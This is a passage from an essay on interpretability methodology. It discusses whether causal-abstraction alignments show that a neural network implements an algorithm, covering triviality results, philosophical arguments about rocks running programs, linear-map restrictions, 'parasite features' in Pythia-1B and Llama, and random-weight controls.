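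The researchers separate fitting from generalising. They describe the map in their proof as extreme overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. But the equality experiments show that generalising isn't enough to establish that a network implements the algorithm. Their test inputs were new random vectors, and untrained networks still scored above 80%. Whether two objects are the same doesn't depend on which objects they are, so a flexible map can learn to compute equality from the activations, even for objects that weren't in its training data. Testing on new inputs can therefore rule out memorisation without ruling out that the map itself learned the task.

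### Rocks that run programs

Philosophers of mind faced a similar problem long before language models existed. According to an early view, a physical system runs a program if we can map its states to the program's states so that the sequence matches. Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B, while a rock warming in the sun passes through four temperatures. If we map the first and third temperatures to A and the others to B, then on this view the rock has run the program. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) traces the best-known triviality arguments of this kind to Hilary Putnam and John Searle.

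David Chalmers replied that matching a single sequence of states isn't enough to implement a program. In his account, a program's state has several components, each realised by its own part of the system, and the causal relations between the parts must match the program's rules. Those rules also cover sequences that didn't happen. The rock doesn't meet this condition because our mapping gives no reason to think the rock would have followed the rules if the program had started in state B.

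The counterfactual requirement doesn't rule out the alignments of untrained networks, because IIA already tests counterfactuals and the constructed map passes every test. The requirement constrains a system only once we have fixed what it means to set a variable. In the XOR example, we decided what "set OR to 1" would do to each hidden state after looking up what the algorithm predicted. Requiring separate parts doesn't help either if any invertible recoding may define them, since the new coordinates then count as separate parts. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that exact agreement under interventions doesn't determine where in the network each high-level variable is represented.

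The new result is narrower in one way than the claim about rocks, because it applies only to networks that preserve their inputs, can produce every output and solve the task. It therefore doesn't show that a network for XOR can be matched to an algorithm for AND.

Geiger and colleagues accept the conclusion. They consider an algorithm for hierarchical equality with variables B1 (whether the first pair matches), B2 (whether the second pair matches) and an output that is 1 if B1 = B2. A second circuit computes D1, which equals B1, and D2, the final answer, computed in one step from all four objects. It outputs D2 and never uses D1. B2 is 1 exactly when D1 = D2, so an invertible recoding turns one circuit into the other, even though most people would say that the second doesn't follow the algorithm. To set B1 to 1 in the second circuit, we set D1 to 1 and replace D2's function with one that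 checks whether the second pair matches.

They argue that nothing is missing here if explaining a system means being able to predict and control it under interventions, and that one could even read the theorem as a recipe for controlling networks. They attribute the feeling that something is wrong to our standards for good explanations. We usually want to know how a system will handle inputs nobody has tried, or how it will behave after further training. If a child really compares each pair separately, she should still succeed when arrows replace faces in one of the pairs, as long as she can tell up from down. A contrived recoding gives us no reason to expect success on new inputs like these.

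This seems right about the purpose of explanations, but it makes "the network implements this algorithm" a much weaker claim than most readers of an interpretability paper would assume.

### Allowing only simple maps

Most researchers avoid the theorem by allowing only linear maps, and often only rotations. This assumes that the network keeps each variable in its own linear subspace. One argument for this assumption is that later parts of a network can easily use information that a weighted sum can extract. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that required a nonlinear map. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have nonlinear variables, since they encode a symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's length.

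If we assume linearity, a low score may mean either that the network lacks the variable or that it encodes it nonlinearly. Allowing only rotations can be too strict even for linearly encoded variables, such as OR and AND in the original XOR network.

Linear maps can also find variables that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes alignments that connect two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and another that changes the output. Suppose a language model has a coordinate g for the gender of a sentence's subject (−1 for "man", 1 for "woman") and a coordinate n for number, and it predicts a plural verb if n is above 0. Both "man" and "woman" have n = −1. We can describe the state by g and w = n − g, so that n = w + g. If we copy g from a "woman" sentence into a "man" sentence while holding w at 0, n rises from −1 to 1 and the model predicts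 "are" instead of "is". Gender seems to control the verb's number only because we held w fixed instead of n.

Such a linear map provably exists whenever the two directions separate inputs and outputs clearly enough, and a similar result has been proved for rotations under stricter conditions. In Pythia-1B, a trained map made the subject's gender control the verb's number. The map was a rotation followed by a linear change to two of the coordinates.

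That example is harmless because nobody would propose the algorithm, but their second one is more worrying. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. Earlier researchers couldn't align this step with Llama 3.1 8B using rotations, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. Sutter and colleagues then moved activations around the two-dimensional plane it had found. The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer by ten. For genuine subject-verb agreement in number in Pythia-1B, by contrast, sentences already lay in the region that produced their own verb form. Ablating the plane in Llama lowered its accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when random planes were ablated. The small drop isn't conclusive, since other components may have compensated.

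These checks help, but judgement is still needed. The researchers define parasite features by requiring that the two directions be causally independent, but they explain this requirement only informally.

Another possible restriction limits how much a map may stretch the activations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defines representations using linear maps that can't make any vector longer. Such a limit might exclude parasite features that depend on amplifying a tiny difference between inputs. Using it means assuming that the variables a network uses cause large differences in its activations.

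### New inputs, and keeping the computation out of the map

Requiring a map to work on new inputs instead assumes that the network handles them by the same mechanism. Some evidence supports this assumption. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle altered versions of a task, such as price comparisons in an unfamiliar currency. But the Pythia and equality results show that the difficulty of the test depends on how the new inputs differ, and the parasite features also worked on held-out examples.

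The equality results suggest a more direct requirement that the network, not the map, do the computing. The map in the XOR example clearly violates this because it contains a list of answers. But nearly every map computes something. Geiger and colleagues build a network by hand in which the neurons ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1) jointly represent whether x1 equals x2. To read off that variable, the map has to check whether the two neurons are equal, which is the last step of the comparison. Few people would object to this, so the requirement should limit how much a map may compute rather than forbid it from computing anything.

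Researchers who used probes argued about the same limit for years. Some restricted how much a probe could memorise, and others measured how a probe's accuracy grew with its complexity, but according to the 2025 paper they never resolved the question. Any such limit assumes that the network stores its variables in a form that is simple by the chosen measure.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a practical alternative, which is to fit the same kind of map to copies of the network with random weights. If every untrained copy scores 100%, as in the Pythia experiments, a score of 100% on the trained model is no evidence that it learned the algorithm. For more specific questions, one can use partly trained checkpoints or randomise a single block of the network. These comparisons assume that the network used as a control doesn't already carry out the algorithm.

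Even this control might not have revealed the error in the networks with a built-in formula. With nonlinear maps, untrained networks for that task often scored a little above 80%, and the trained ones scored nearly 100% for both formulas. The wrong formula could therefore have outscored the untrained networks by as wide a margin as the right one, and only the rotations distinguished the two formulas.
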